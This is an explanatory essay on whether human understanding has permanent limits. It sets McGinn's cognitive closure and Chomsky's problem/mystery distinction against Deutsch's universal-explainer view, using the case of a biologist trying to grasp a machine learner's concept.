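# Cognitive Closure and Universal Explainers: Two Views of the Limits of Human Understanding

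## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers of mind and of science have long disagreed about whether some truths are permanently beyond human understanding because of the kind of mind people have, as the properties of electrons are beyond a dog's. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, connect the modern form of this worry with Darwin, who admitted in a letter of 1881 to a "horrid doubt" about whether to trust the convictions of a human mind that developed from the minds of lower animals.

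Suppose a learner, either a machine or a creature from another planet, studies the same world we do and learns far more from it than any person can. It sorts tissue samples into groups that predict very well which patients will fall ill, using a concept that no human word matches. A biologist wants to know what the samples in a group have in common and why it matters. If she had decades, a patient teacher, computers and good colleagues, could she come to understand the concept?

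Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, and Noam Chomsky, the American linguist, hold that she might never manage it. McGinn calls this predicament cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which lie within a species' cognitive reach, from mysteries, which lie outside it. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel have defended related views, and Owen Flanagan named the group the "new mysterians", after a rock band. David Deutsch, a physicist who laid the foundations of quantum computation, holds the opposite view, that people are universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any being can. McGinn formed his view while thinking about consciousness and free will, which have no agreed answers to check against. A machine that outlearns people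 would provide a different kind of case, in which the machine already has the concept that people are trying to grasp.

### Concepts

The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought. Someone with the concepts of a bird, a whale and flying can think that birds fly and also, falsely, that whales fly. This freedom to recombine separates having a concept from merely sorting things correctly. English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking. Similarly, the biologist might train herself to sort samples by eye exactly as the learner does and still lack the learner's concept.

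A concept also differs from the beliefs that go with it. A patient who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles has a false belief about arthritis, but he still has the concept. So the biologist can have the learner's concepts without sharing everything it believes about its groups. Taken alone, this makes having a concept look too easy, because she could coin a word for "whatever the learner is sorting by" and use it from the first day. That would not satisfy her, and neither side in the dispute means so little by "having a concept".

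Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views: concepts are representations in the mind, or abilities (to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about cats), or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. Choosing among these views does not settle whether there are concepts people cannot acquire. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract, has argued that if concepts were mental representations, it would make no sense to speak of concepts that nobody will ever acquire. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that a type of representation can exist without any instance in anyone's head, just as a type of word can exist before anyone utters it.

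How people get new concepts matters more. If learning only rearranged the concepts a child already had, those concepts would fix what an adult could ever think, and a mysterian would only need to find something they could not express. The psychologist Susan Carey has argued from detailed studies of children that a child who acquires the concept of a natural number can then think things that no combination of her earlier concepts could express. If Carey is right, the human stock of concepts can grow, though perhaps only in certain directions.

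A learned representation is the nearest thing machines have to a concept. A neural network is a large array of simple arithmetic units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of their connections until the network's outputs fit the training examples. The network's learned representation of an input is the pattern of numbers that the input produces inside it. Inputs with similar patterns are often alike in some way that helps with the task. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these patterns represent and how the network uses them, in terms people can follow.

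### Theories, explanations and understanding

A theory is a connected set of claims about some part of the world, from which people can work out what to expect. An explanation is an answer to the question of why something is so. The philosopher Carl Hempel gave an influential account of good explanations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates with a rusting metal bar. To explain the rust, a person states the initial conditions (damp air, a bar of a certain composition) and a law-like generalisation that connects such conditions with rust. The explanation succeeds if a sentence describing the rusting follows from these. Other philosophers object that this account makes explanation entirely a matter of how a person's beliefs relate to each other. They think an explanation succeeds by identifying real connections in the world, above all causes, and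 that the derivation is at best a means of doing so.

Understanding requires more than knowledge. A person can see that it is raining without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. To understand even a small event like a spilt cup of coffee, she has to connect it with something else, such as her knee hitting the table. Robert Nozick added that to understand something, we also place it among possibilities and see what would have happened otherwise.

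On this account, the biologist understands the learner's concept when she can say what the samples in a group share, explain how that leads to illness, and work out what would change if a sample were different. A complete list of the learner's verdicts would not enable her to do any of these things. Whether she must also find the concept intuitive is a separate question, since a person can have an accurate theory without finding it intuitive.

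### In principle and in practice

Deutsch and McGinn both make claims about what people can do in principle, which can be very different from what they can do in practice. Elementary logic gives an example. To find out whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case, one can write each combination of true and false for its basic parts as a row in a table, then check the rows one by one. Anyone who can check one row understands the whole method, but some tables are too long for anyone ever to finish, because every extra part doubles the number of rows. Ten parts give 1,024 rows, which a person could check in an afternoon. Three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

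A hard limit is one that no amount of time, teaching or tools can overcome. With a soft limit, progress gets harder but has no fixed stopping point. Boudry, writing in The Conversation, complains that mysterians picture inquiry as running into a brick wall and overlook the possibility that it sinks slowly into a quagmire, where each advance takes more effort than the last. The biologist might notice little difference, since she could die without her answer in either case, but McGinn would be right only if the limit were hard.

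Boudry also asks whether the limits in question are those of the mind alone or of the mind with its aids. People cannot see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but they can detect it with the right instrument. Paper extends memory, and mathematical models let climate scientists handle more interlocking processes than anyone could hold in mind. The opening case gives the biologist all such help, so it concerns the limits of the aided mind, meaning a person together with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people.

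### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Deutsch's side of the dispute draws on the theory of computation. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that models what a person does when calculating by rote. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite list of rules determines everything the machine does. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. The tape never runs out, and there is no limit on how long the machine may run.

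In *Turing Machines*, De Mol (2018) gives the rules for a machine that adds two whole numbers. The number n appears on the tape as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 is written as four ones and 4 as five. A single 0 separates the two rows, and blank squares count as 0. The machine starts in state 1 at the leftmost one.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rule | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
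| 2 | write 1, move left, go to state 3 | leave it, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | leave it, move right, go to state 4 | leave it, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | no rule | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 3 and 4, the machine erases the first 1, moves right to the gap and writes a 1 there, then moves back to the left end, erases another 1 and stops. None of these steps requires knowing what a number is. The tape started with nine 1s and now has eight, which stand for 7.

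Turing then showed how to build one machine, called a universal machine, that can do the work of all the others. He found a way to write any machine's rules as a string of letters, in the same notation as the record of what that machine does. The universal machine's tape holds, in separate regions, the rules of the machine it is imitating and a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. At each step, the universal machine finds the rule that fits the latest entry in the record and writes the next entry. It can do a different job if it is given a different list of rules. Modern computers similarly keep programs and data together in memory.

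According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for an effective method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. No one has proved the thesis, because "effective" is an informal idea, but the evidence is strong. Several quite different attempts to define computation exactly defined the same class of functions, and nobody has found a counterexample.

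Turing also made the converse point that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". So if the capable learner is an ordinary computer program, the biologist could in principle work through every step of its sorting by hand. But she could do so without understanding it. By the fourth condition, a clerk can carry out an effective method with no idea what it is for, and Turing himself described such clerical work as done "without understanding". Anyone who argues from universal computation to universal understanding therefore has to explain how a person gets from carrying out the steps to understanding them.

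The 1936 thesis is about people following rules and leaves open what nature can do. In 1985 Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed the much stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Church's and Turing's arguments don't support this claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying a familiar equation could behave in ways that no Turing machine can reproduce, but no one knows whether the starting conditions they used are physically possible. If the stronger claim is false, some learner might use a process that the biologist could not follow on paper even in principle.

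### What a claim of closure requires

Vlerick and Boudry spell out three conditions for cognitive closure that are mostly implicit in McGinn's writings. The limit must come from the knower's own cognition, it must hold in principle, and it must be complete, so that the knower cannot arrive at a true theory of the thing at all. They take each condition to be necessary and the three together to be sufficient.

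Most human ignorance doesn't meet the requirement that the limit hold in principle. If the biologist runs out of money or loses interest, that doesn't show a limit of her mind. The same requirement makes closure hard to establish. Vlerick and Boudry argue that a mysterian has to rule out all possible future science as well as current science. This is a fair objection, but Deutsch's claim is hard to establish for a similar reason. It covers every explanation that any being could create, and no number of human successes could establish that.

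Completeness is the condition most open to dispute. It implies that the biologist was not closed to the learner's groups if she ends up with a true theory of them, even one that is forty pages long and that she never feels comfortable with. Vlerick and Boudry have a good reason for reading McGinn this way. When philosophers feel that they have understood consciousness, he dismisses them because their theories are false, so he evidently cares more about truth than about the feeling. But his definition also contains the words "grasp" and "understanding", and a mysterian could use those words to argue that the biologist is still closed to the groups, even with her forty-page theory.

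To show what it means for the source of a limit to be cognitive, Vlerick and Boudry give two examples of non-cognitive limits, which a better mind would not overcome. People cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of their position in space and time, and a cleverer extraterrestrial in the same place would see no further. If some natural events have no determining cause, even a godlike mind could not predict them with certainty. Peacocke gives a third example, that people might never acquire some concepts because the expanding sun will have destroyed humanity first.

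Undecidable problems belong with these. The best known is the halting problem, which is to find one method for determining whether any given Turing machine will eventually stop on any given input. If a machine H could do this, someone could build a machine D that takes the description of any machine and uses H to find out whether that machine stops when given its own description. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own description, D would therefore stop if and only if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

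The proof applies to every computer that a Turing machine can imitate, including one that runs a far more capable learner. It rules out a single method for all cases, but particular cases can still be settled. It does not show a failure of understanding, since people understand both the problem and why no such method exists. The proof does not cover machines that a Turing machine cannot imitate. An imaginary machine that did each step in half the time of the one before would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and could find the answer. No one knows whether physics allows any machine of this kind. If it does, a learner that had one would have answers that people lack until they got one too.

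## Cognitive closure: McGinn's definition and argument

McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), a paper on how brains produce consciousness. He defined a type of mind M as closed to a property P when the "concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P".

Closure is therefore always closure for some type of mind. Armadillos cannot do elementary arithmetic but people can, so arithmetic is only "relatively" closed, in McGinn's term. A problem would be absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn argues that the problem of consciousness is closed to human minds. He leaves open whether it is closed to all possible minds, though he says he would not be surprised if it were.

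The definition also concerns how a mind gets its concepts. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that every idea is a copy of an earlier sense impression. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he asks what a mind that did work this way could know. It could never form the concept of a molecule, since it never perceives one. It could notice that a gas in a sealed vessel presses harder as it gets hotter, and wonder whether this had to be so, but it could not reach the molecular theory that answers the question. More time and a better memory would not help, because it would still have no way to get the concept.

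A property does not become unreal or supernatural because some mind is closed to it. Radio waves, which humans cannot see, are as real as visible light. The first tenet McGinn lists in a blog post, *Mysterianism Revisited*, is that unknowability does not imply non-existence. He calls his position transcendental naturalism because he thinks the answers to some questions transcend human abilities but are as much a part of nature as any others. In *The Problem of Philosophy*, McGinn (1994) imagines creatures who find consciousness easy to explain but are baffled by digestion.

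### The property that links brain and consciousness

McGinn uses P to mean the property of the brain that makes its owner conscious. He argues that P must exist but doesn't try to say what it is. Brain states evidently cause conscious states, and McGinn finds it implausible that this has no explanation. He also refuses to explain it by a miracle. He draws a parallel with life, which we know came from lifeless matter. We therefore expect some natural property of organised matter to explain how life arose, whether or not anyone can find out what that property is.

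P need not be complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and is common among animals, whereas language came late and only humans have it. Language is therefore probably harder to build, yet linguists have made progress in understanding it. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn verified in June 2026, reports that McGinn now separates a thing's objective difficulty, which depends on its complexity, from how hard it is for a particular kind of mind to understand. By this account, consciousness is objectively an easy problem that people may never solve. McGinn wrote in 1989 that the problem will still stump our descendants, however large their frontal lobes become, if they go on forming their concepts from perception and introspection.

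### The argument of 1989

In outline, the argument that people cannot reach P has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some natural property P of the brain explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. Introspection, the awareness each person has of her own experiences, cannot reveal P.
3. Perception of the brain cannot reveal P.
4. Inference from what people perceive in the brain yields only concepts of the kind that explain physical facts, and P is not of that kind.
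5. People have no other way to form a concept of P.
6. Therefore human minds are closed to P.

Some philosophers would reject the argument because they think they already know what P is. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, identify P with the causal role of brain states. McGinn answers that if this were the solution, and we could discover pain's causal role by reflecting on the ordinary concept of pain, it would be amazing that anyone had ever felt there was a problem. This is a fair reply to functionalists who rely on analysing everyday concepts, but it has less force against those who expect psychology and neuroscience to discover the causal roles.

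The premise about introspection is the least controversial. A person who attends closely to her headache learns what it is like but nothing about how her neurons produce it. But McGinn supports the premise with a more contentious argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. He thinks people could understand the correct theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation only if they grasped that experience, and that nobody can grasp a kind of experience she has never had. The theory would therefore be closed to them. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of the book in which McGinn reprinted the paper, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) complains that McGinn assumes these limits on what people can conceive and never argues for them. Even if McGinn is right about bats, the bat argument only rules out a theory that covers every conscious creature, so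 a theory of human experience could still be possible.

For perception, McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks this is because the senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to account for an experience. Dennett counts seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of the argument and says that anyone trained in cognitive science would challenge every claim the word introduces. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of equivocating on "understanding", since people might form a true theory without being able to make intuitive sense of it.

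Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that this premise conflicts with the premise that P is natural. If no spatial property can explain consciousness, and P does explain it, then P is not spatial. But philosophers call Descartes's theory of an immaterial soul non-naturalistic because he held that nothing spatial could explain consciousness. By the same standard, McGinn's solution is not naturalistic either. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, replies that there is no contradiction. McGinn could avoid the conflict by saying that P is spatial in some way that human senses cannot present. He would then need a new reason for thinking that the senses cannot present it, because his original reason was that P is not spatial.

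The argument depends most on the premise about inference, because science constantly goes beyond what anyone can perceive. Physicists have the concept of an electron, for example, though nobody can see one. McGinn replies that a principle of homogeneity governs how people get such concepts. We arrive at the concept of a molecule by thinking of visible objects and imagining much smaller ones of the same general kind. Doing the same with what we see in the brain would only give us concepts of smaller brain parts. He then considers a more liberal method, in which scientists introduce whatever best explains their data. He thinks this fails too, because all the data scientists get from looking at a brain are physical, and physical facts have physical explanations. They would never need to mention consciousness to explain these data, so they would never need to mention the property that explains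 consciousness.

Quantum mechanics is a good counterexample to the simpler version of homogeneity. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, explain that physicists describe a quantum state with complex numbers, whose squared magnitudes give the probabilities of different measurement outcomes. A state described this way is very far from a smaller version of anything visible. McGinn can still say that physicists introduced these concepts to explain physical data, so the example doesn't refute the more liberal version.

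But that version has a gap. A scientist who studies consciousness looks at brains, but she also asks people what they are experiencing, and she knows from her own case what their answers mean. Her data are correlations between brain states and experiences, so they include consciousness from the start. McGinn himself says that some theory must account for "the psychophysical correlations we observe", and he concludes that inference cannot reach P from "empirical studies of the brain alone". In an undergraduate thesis, *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, Bevandić (2017) asks whether the separate failures of introspection and perception show that people cannot know P at all. They would not if people could reason from both together. McGinn rejects the idea that people can make sense of a connection only when a single faculty reveals both ends of it, pointing out that nobody would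 say this about sight and touch. Yet he gives little reason why inference from the combined data must fail.

He also weakens the claim that people have no other route to P. McGinn says mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection. A mind that formed all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones, including those of the brain and consciousness, might find the problem easy, and he suggests that God's mind could be like this. People form only some of their concepts this way. But physicists have combined mathematical concepts with observation for centuries, and McGinn doesn't explain why people who study the brain could not do the same.

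Dennett thinks that suitable concepts may already exist. Elsewhere in the same book, McGinn says that a solution would need a level of description that is neither experiential nor about physical hardware, and that makes the link between the two intelligible. Dennett thinks this describes very well what cognitive scientists are developing when they explain the brain in terms of software. McGinn would say that they have changed the subject, a habit he came to regard as typical of philosophy.

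### Four responses and a conjecture

In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn extended closure from consciousness to the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. In a summary a year later, he described four ways in which philosophers respond when one of these things seems impossible, and gave them the acronym DIME. Some Domesticate the thing by reducing it to something familiar, for example by saying that a conscious state is just a state of the nervous system. Others call it Irreducible, a basic fact with no explanation. Others resort to Magic, such as an immaterial soul that acts on the brain. Others Eliminate it, for example by saying that consciousness does not exist.

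McGinn rejects all four. He thinks philosophers move unhappily from one to another because the true theory is out of their reach, and that anyone who had it would not be tempted by any of the four. He lists other signs of closure, such as a stubborn lack of progress that the subject's complexity does not explain, and the feeling that one lacks the concepts needed to begin. He presents closure as a hypothesis, one he thinks explains these signs better than its rivals do. One rival, which he invents for comparison, is that children between five and eight could master philosophy if trained in time.

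The signs are weaker evidence than McGinn suggests. The DIME pattern is evidence of closure only if all four responses are wrong, and a philosopher who holds one of them thinks it is right. McGinn himself changed his position on free will. In a footnote to the 1989 paper, he denied that any unknowable property reconciles free will with the laws of nature. He thought the concept of free will was internally incoherent, and that eliminating free will was therefore much more reasonable than eliminating consciousness. By 1994 he had put free will on the list of topics where elimination is a symptom of closure. If he could mistake a mystery for a confusion, or a confusion for a mystery, the signs are not a very reliable way to tell the two apart.

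McGinn wanted something more like a theory of how human reason works, from which its limits would follow. He started from our ability to build endlessly many sentences from a fixed stock of words. Chomsky had speculated that our ability with numbers is a by-product of this power to combine. McGinn adds that if the same power were combined with the way vision represents space, it would produce a mind good at thinking about material objects, which are also made of parts in various arrangements. He calls the result the CALM conjecture, for Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings. The conjecture is, roughly, that people can understand whatever consists of simple elements that combine by laws into wholes, where the properties of the wholes depend on those of the elements, and that they cannot understand anything else.

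Geometry, grammar, physics and even biology fit the pattern, and people have done well in them. McGinn thinks consciousness does not fit it. A sensation is not made of neurons in the sense that a sentence is made of words or a table is made of molecules. The parts and the rules for combining them explain a new sentence or a new arrangement of particles. Nothing comparable explains how experience appears in a brain, so he concludes that the brain must also work by some principle that is not combinatorial.

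Boudry and colleagues call CALM speculative and say it has little to do with current cognitive science. Quantum entanglement is also a difficult case for it. Two entangled particles have a joint state that separate descriptions of each particle cannot determine, yet physicists have an exact theory of it. McGinn could reply that the mathematics still builds the joint state from simpler ones by rule. But if that is enough for CALM, any mathematical theory would seem to qualify, and he would need to explain why none could cover consciousness. His only reason for denying that experience is a combination of neural elements is that nobody can see how it could be, which was also the basis of his premise about perception.

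### Showing that a mystery is permanent

Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn claims to know too much. To show that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, he has to know about the nature of consciousness, the human mind, and why the two do not match. They argue that this requires more knowledge of consciousness than his own theory allows him. They add that he must also rule out future science that uses any combination of tools that might help. They quote what Dennett wrote in 2017 about philosophers who frame a question they call unanswerable: "you set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

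The charge of paradox is a little hasty. A person can know one condition that a solution must meet without knowing the solution, and that may be enough to show that a certain method will never find it. The proof about the halting problem rules out every possible method without examining each one, because the theory of computation defines "method" exactly. McGinn would need an equally exact account of how humans form concepts to prove his claim, and nobody has one. CALM, the closest he comes, is itself a conjecture.

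McGinn's answer to the point about tools is stronger for consciousness than for most subjects. Dennett points out that an unaided brain probably could not grasp long division, but that people manage it with pencil and paper. McGinn can reply that a brain scanner only gives people more to look at, which will not help if nothing they could perceive would reveal P. But he also compares a mind looking for philosophical truth to a body trying to fly, and mocks people who insist that humans could fly if they flapped their arms in exactly the right way. This comparison supports Dennett's point about tools, because humans cannot fly by flapping their arms but do fly in aeroplanes.

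Boudry and colleagues credit the philosopher Uriah Kriegel (2003) with a more consistent and more radical mysterianism, on which people also do not know why consciousness seems mysterious to them. This version avoids the charge of claiming too much knowledge, but it also removes McGinn's main grounds for thinking that the mystery is permanent, since a problem that people merely haven't solved yet might feel just the same. Nor could the biologist use it to find out whether her learner's concept was closed to her. McGinn has recently moved some way towards this version. In a 2026 post that Kuhn quotes, he writes of "the how-mystery and the mystery of that mystery", although he also told Kuhn that he only gets interesting when he explains why the mystery exists.

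Kriegel himself may be a poor example of a mysterian, because in Bevandić's account his 2003 argument attacks McGinn. Kriegel holds that nobody can understand a problem without being able to understand what would solve it. To understand the question "Does John love Mary?", a person must understand both "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary", though she need not know which is true. Logicians identify a question by its set of possible answers, and Kriegel does the same for problems and their solutions. On his view, if people could not conceive of anything that would solve the problem of consciousness, they would not fully understand the problem. Dennett similarly asks McGinn for an actual creature that understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. He rejects the example of a monkey that cannot grasp electrons, because the monkey cannot grasp questions about them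 either.

In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioğlu rejects Kriegel's argument, and there is good reason to doubt it. Kriegel's examples are questions whose possible answers use the concepts already in the question, but many questions about how or why something happens have answers that need other concepts. People wondered why children resemble their parents long before anyone had the concept of a gene, and they understood their question well enough. Kriegel could say that they were able to acquire the concept later, but his examples do not show that this is always so. The gene example does not help McGinn much either, because people did acquire the concept. McGinn's imaginary Humean mind, which wonders about the gas and can never form the concept of a molecule, fits Dennett's description exactly, but neither McGinn nor anyone else has found a real mind like it.

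### Beyond consciousness

McGinn does not discuss machines' concepts in these writings, so any conclusion about the biologist's learner has to be inferred from his views. The 1989 argument gives no reason to think that the learner's concept is closed to the biologist. That argument depends on P having to connect experience with a brain that people can only observe from outside. The learner's groups connect the state of some tissue with a later illness, and both are physical facts of the sort that scientists already explain by inference. The concept may be very complex, but McGinn explicitly denies that complexity puts P out of reach.

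If the learner is a neural network, CALM seems to imply that people could understand its concepts. Anyone with access to the network can read the strength of every connection, so whatever it computes is a lawful combination of simple, known elements, and McGinn says that people can understand what conforms to CALM. It would be odd for a mysterian to hold that people can never understand such a machine, when by his own account human reason is good at understanding things of this kind.

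He could still resist the conclusion. A few physical laws let people understand many arrangements of matter, but a network may have billions of connection strengths that no short rule explains. McGinn distinguishes limits on which concepts a mind can have from limits on what it can do with them, such as limits of memory and attention. Someone might have every concept she needed and still be unable to combine them into a theory. If the biologist fails, this is the most likely reason. But paper, computers and colleagues all make up for shortages of memory and attention, so none of this shows that her limit is impossible to overcome.

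McGinn might also point out that meaning is on his list of mysteries. If he is right, nobody can explain how a pattern of numbers in a machine comes to stand for anything. But on his view, nobody can explain how this happens in human brains either, and people still learn concepts from each other. The biologist could learn what the learner's groups have in common without a theory of how any concept is possible. Similarly, if the learner turned out to be conscious, McGinn would say that people could not explain how its circuits produced experience, but this would have no bearing on the tissue samples.

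McGinn has recently taken a broader view that is less encouraging for her. In the blog post *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he proposes as a law of biology that every organism is built to know some things and not others. His examples include memories that fade, sentences with too many embedded clauses to follow, logical arguments that become too complex, and decimals that never end. He says the intellect is not a "universal machine", whereas Deutsch believes it is. If an argument can be closed to people because it has too many steps, so can a network's concept.

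But this is a much weaker kind of closure than the one he defined in 1989. Most of these examples are soft limits, which an aided mind can push back. A reader who gets lost in a long sentence, for instance, can write it out and work through it clause by clause. McGinn also says that people are closed "de facto not de jure", meaning that a mind that knew everything is logically possible, but evolution did not supply one because it would have used too much energy for too little benefit. A limit that arose in this way could still be hard, because people may also be unable to build what evolution did not supply. But where the missing capacity is memory or calculation, a computer can often supply it easily. McGinn accepts that people know many things that never helped anyone to survive, as by-products of abilities that did, and he says that other areas of knowledge must be examined case by case.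 His law is therefore not enough to establish whether the learner's concept is within the biologist's reach.

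## Problems and mysteries: Chomsky's argument from biological endowment

Chomsky argues that because human beings are organisms, and every organism's abilities have limits, people should expect some questions to be beyond them, even if they cannot tell which. McGinn usually starts instead from a question that people have failed to answer and infers a limit in the mind from that failure.

### Two versions of the distinction

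Chomsky's first account of problems and mysteries, in the mid-1970s, was fairly modest. He called a question about language or mind a problem if researchers could approach it with methods and concepts they already understood moderately well, and a mystery if it was still as obscure as when someone first asked it. He admitted that this division partly reflected his own judgement of what current ideas had achieved or might achieve, and that others would divide the questions differently.

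In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* (2016), Chomsky describes his old proposal in stronger terms, as distinguishing problems, "which fall within our cognitive capacities", from mysteries, which do not. Under the earlier version, heredity was a mystery until people had the concept of a gene, but under the later version it was always a problem, since people were able to solve it. Chomsky may have had both versions in mind from the start, because Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, lists a work of his from 1975 among those that argue for closure. Even so, whether a question is a problem or a mystery under the earlier version is poor evidence of which it is under the later one.

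Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, adds that mysteries, like McGinn's closure, are relative to a type of mind. Rats may be unable to solve a problem that people can solve. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot match without instruments, and Chomsky counts this as a mystery for humans. The insect example is weak because an ant can find its way home without understanding navigation, and a person who lacks the instinct can study how the ant does it.

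The later version of Chomsky's argument also covers questions that people cannot ask. Chomsky thinks that our innate structure lets us formulate a rich variety of questions but stops us from formulating others that a different mind might recognise as the right ones. This avoids Dennett's challenge to McGinn to produce a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer, but it also means that nobody can give an example of such a question.

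Chomsky distinguishes these mysteries from questions that people could answer if they had the evidence. Researchers learned much of what they know about human vision from invasive experiments on cats and monkeys. They cannot study language that way, because no other animal has anything comparable and such experiments on people would be unethical. The biologist Richard Lewontin said of the evolution of cognition that "we cannot know. Tough luck." He meant that the evidence is gone, so even a better mind could not find the answer.

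### The science-forming faculty

Chomsky attributes the human ability to do science to a "science-forming faculty", which he defined loosely in 2000 as whatever parts of the mind "enter into naturalistic inquiry". He models it on the language faculty. Young children learn the grammar of their language without lessons, from the speech they hear. Chomsky argues that this speech is too small a sample to single out the right grammar, since many sets of rules would fit it. He concludes that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that restricts which grammars they will consider. This restriction makes learning possible, but it also means that there could be languages, perhaps natural to some other species, that no human child could pick up.

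Scientists face a similar difficulty, because any set of observations fits indefinitely many hypotheses. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called forming explanatory hypotheses "abduction", and he insisted that the mind works with only a narrow range of "admissible" ones. Chomsky adopts this idea, arguing that the science-forming faculty gives people a limited array of hypotheses and that the rest are either "inaccessible to us altogether, or too remote in some accessibility hierarchy" for people to reach in practice.

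The limit on understanding would be hard if a hypothesis were inaccessible, but only soft if it were remote, since time, tools or luck might help us reach it. Chomsky does not say which kind of limit he expects, and the idea of a restricted faculty is consistent with both.

A good teacher might also help someone overcome a limit of this sort. Peirce was concerned with which hypotheses people think of, whereas the biologist in the opening case only needs to be able to understand a concept the learner already has. Chomsky could reply that even a child surrounded by speakers of a language outside universal grammar would not learn it. But Vlerick points out that such a language might be impossible to learn only in the way children learn a first language. An adult linguist could perhaps work out its rules slowly, as she would work out a code.

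The French philosopher Pierre Jacob, reviewing *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, doubts the comparison with language for a related reason. Nobody teaches infants grammar, but people learn scientific theories through explicit teaching. Science also depends on cooperation and public disagreement. So even if universal grammar is real, it is a poor guide to what a community of scientists can know.

The philosopher John Collins (2002), in *On the very idea of a science forming faculty*, examines two kinds of argument for the faculty and finds both inadequate. He accepts that one can coherently call particular questions problems or mysteries, but denies that a science-forming faculty best explains the evidence for any general division between them, even a fairly loose one. There are other explanations of why science has done well in some areas and badly in others. For example, some things are easier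 to measure or to isolate in a laboratory, and Chomsky himself points out that ethics rules out many experiments on people.

Collins returned to the subject in *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), where he discusses Chomsky's suggestion that convergence is a key sign of the faculty. Scientists tend to settle on the same theory even though their observations would fit many others. Something in their minds might explain this agreement, since the observations alone don't seem to, and the social facts about how scientists work seem to explain it even less.

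Scientists' agreement on theories is much weaker evidence for a special faculty than children's agreement on a grammar. Scientists read the same textbooks and do experiments designed to eliminate rival theories, while children come to agree within a few years without doing either. A defender of the faculty can answer that each theory had to occur to somebody before it was in any textbook, and that scientists ignore most of the hypotheses that fit their data without ever testing them. This is a good answer, but it only shows that people favour some hypotheses over others, perhaps out of a general preference for simple theories that any successful learner might share. One could test this by seeing whether learners built very differently from us reach the same theories from the same data. If they did, the convergence would be better evidence about the world, or about learning in general, than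 about a human faculty.

Chomsky could also use his loose definition, by which the faculty is whatever people use when they do science. Nobody would then deny that it exists. But it would no longer resemble universal grammar, which consists of particular principles with particular consequences, and we could not infer from its existence where human understanding stops.

### From limits to mysteries

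The argument from endowment does not need a special faculty for science. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Humans are organisms, and their genetic endowment enables them to grow into their mature form.
2. An endowment that makes some kinds of development possible rules out others.
3. Cognitive abilities are no exception.
4. Therefore human cognitive abilities have limits.
5. Therefore some questions are mysteries for humans.

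Chomsky thinks people should call this position "truism" instead of "mysterianism". The first premise is a truism, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology, and so is the second if read carefully. Whatever enables a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevents it from growing wings. Chomsky adds that an organism whose genes imposed no constraints would be a shapeless creature moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. But he sometimes puts the point too strongly. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a conversation between the two linguists, he says that people can run 100 metres because they cannot fly, though many birds can do both. A body built to do one thing will be unable to do some others, but we cannot work out which ones from this principle alone.

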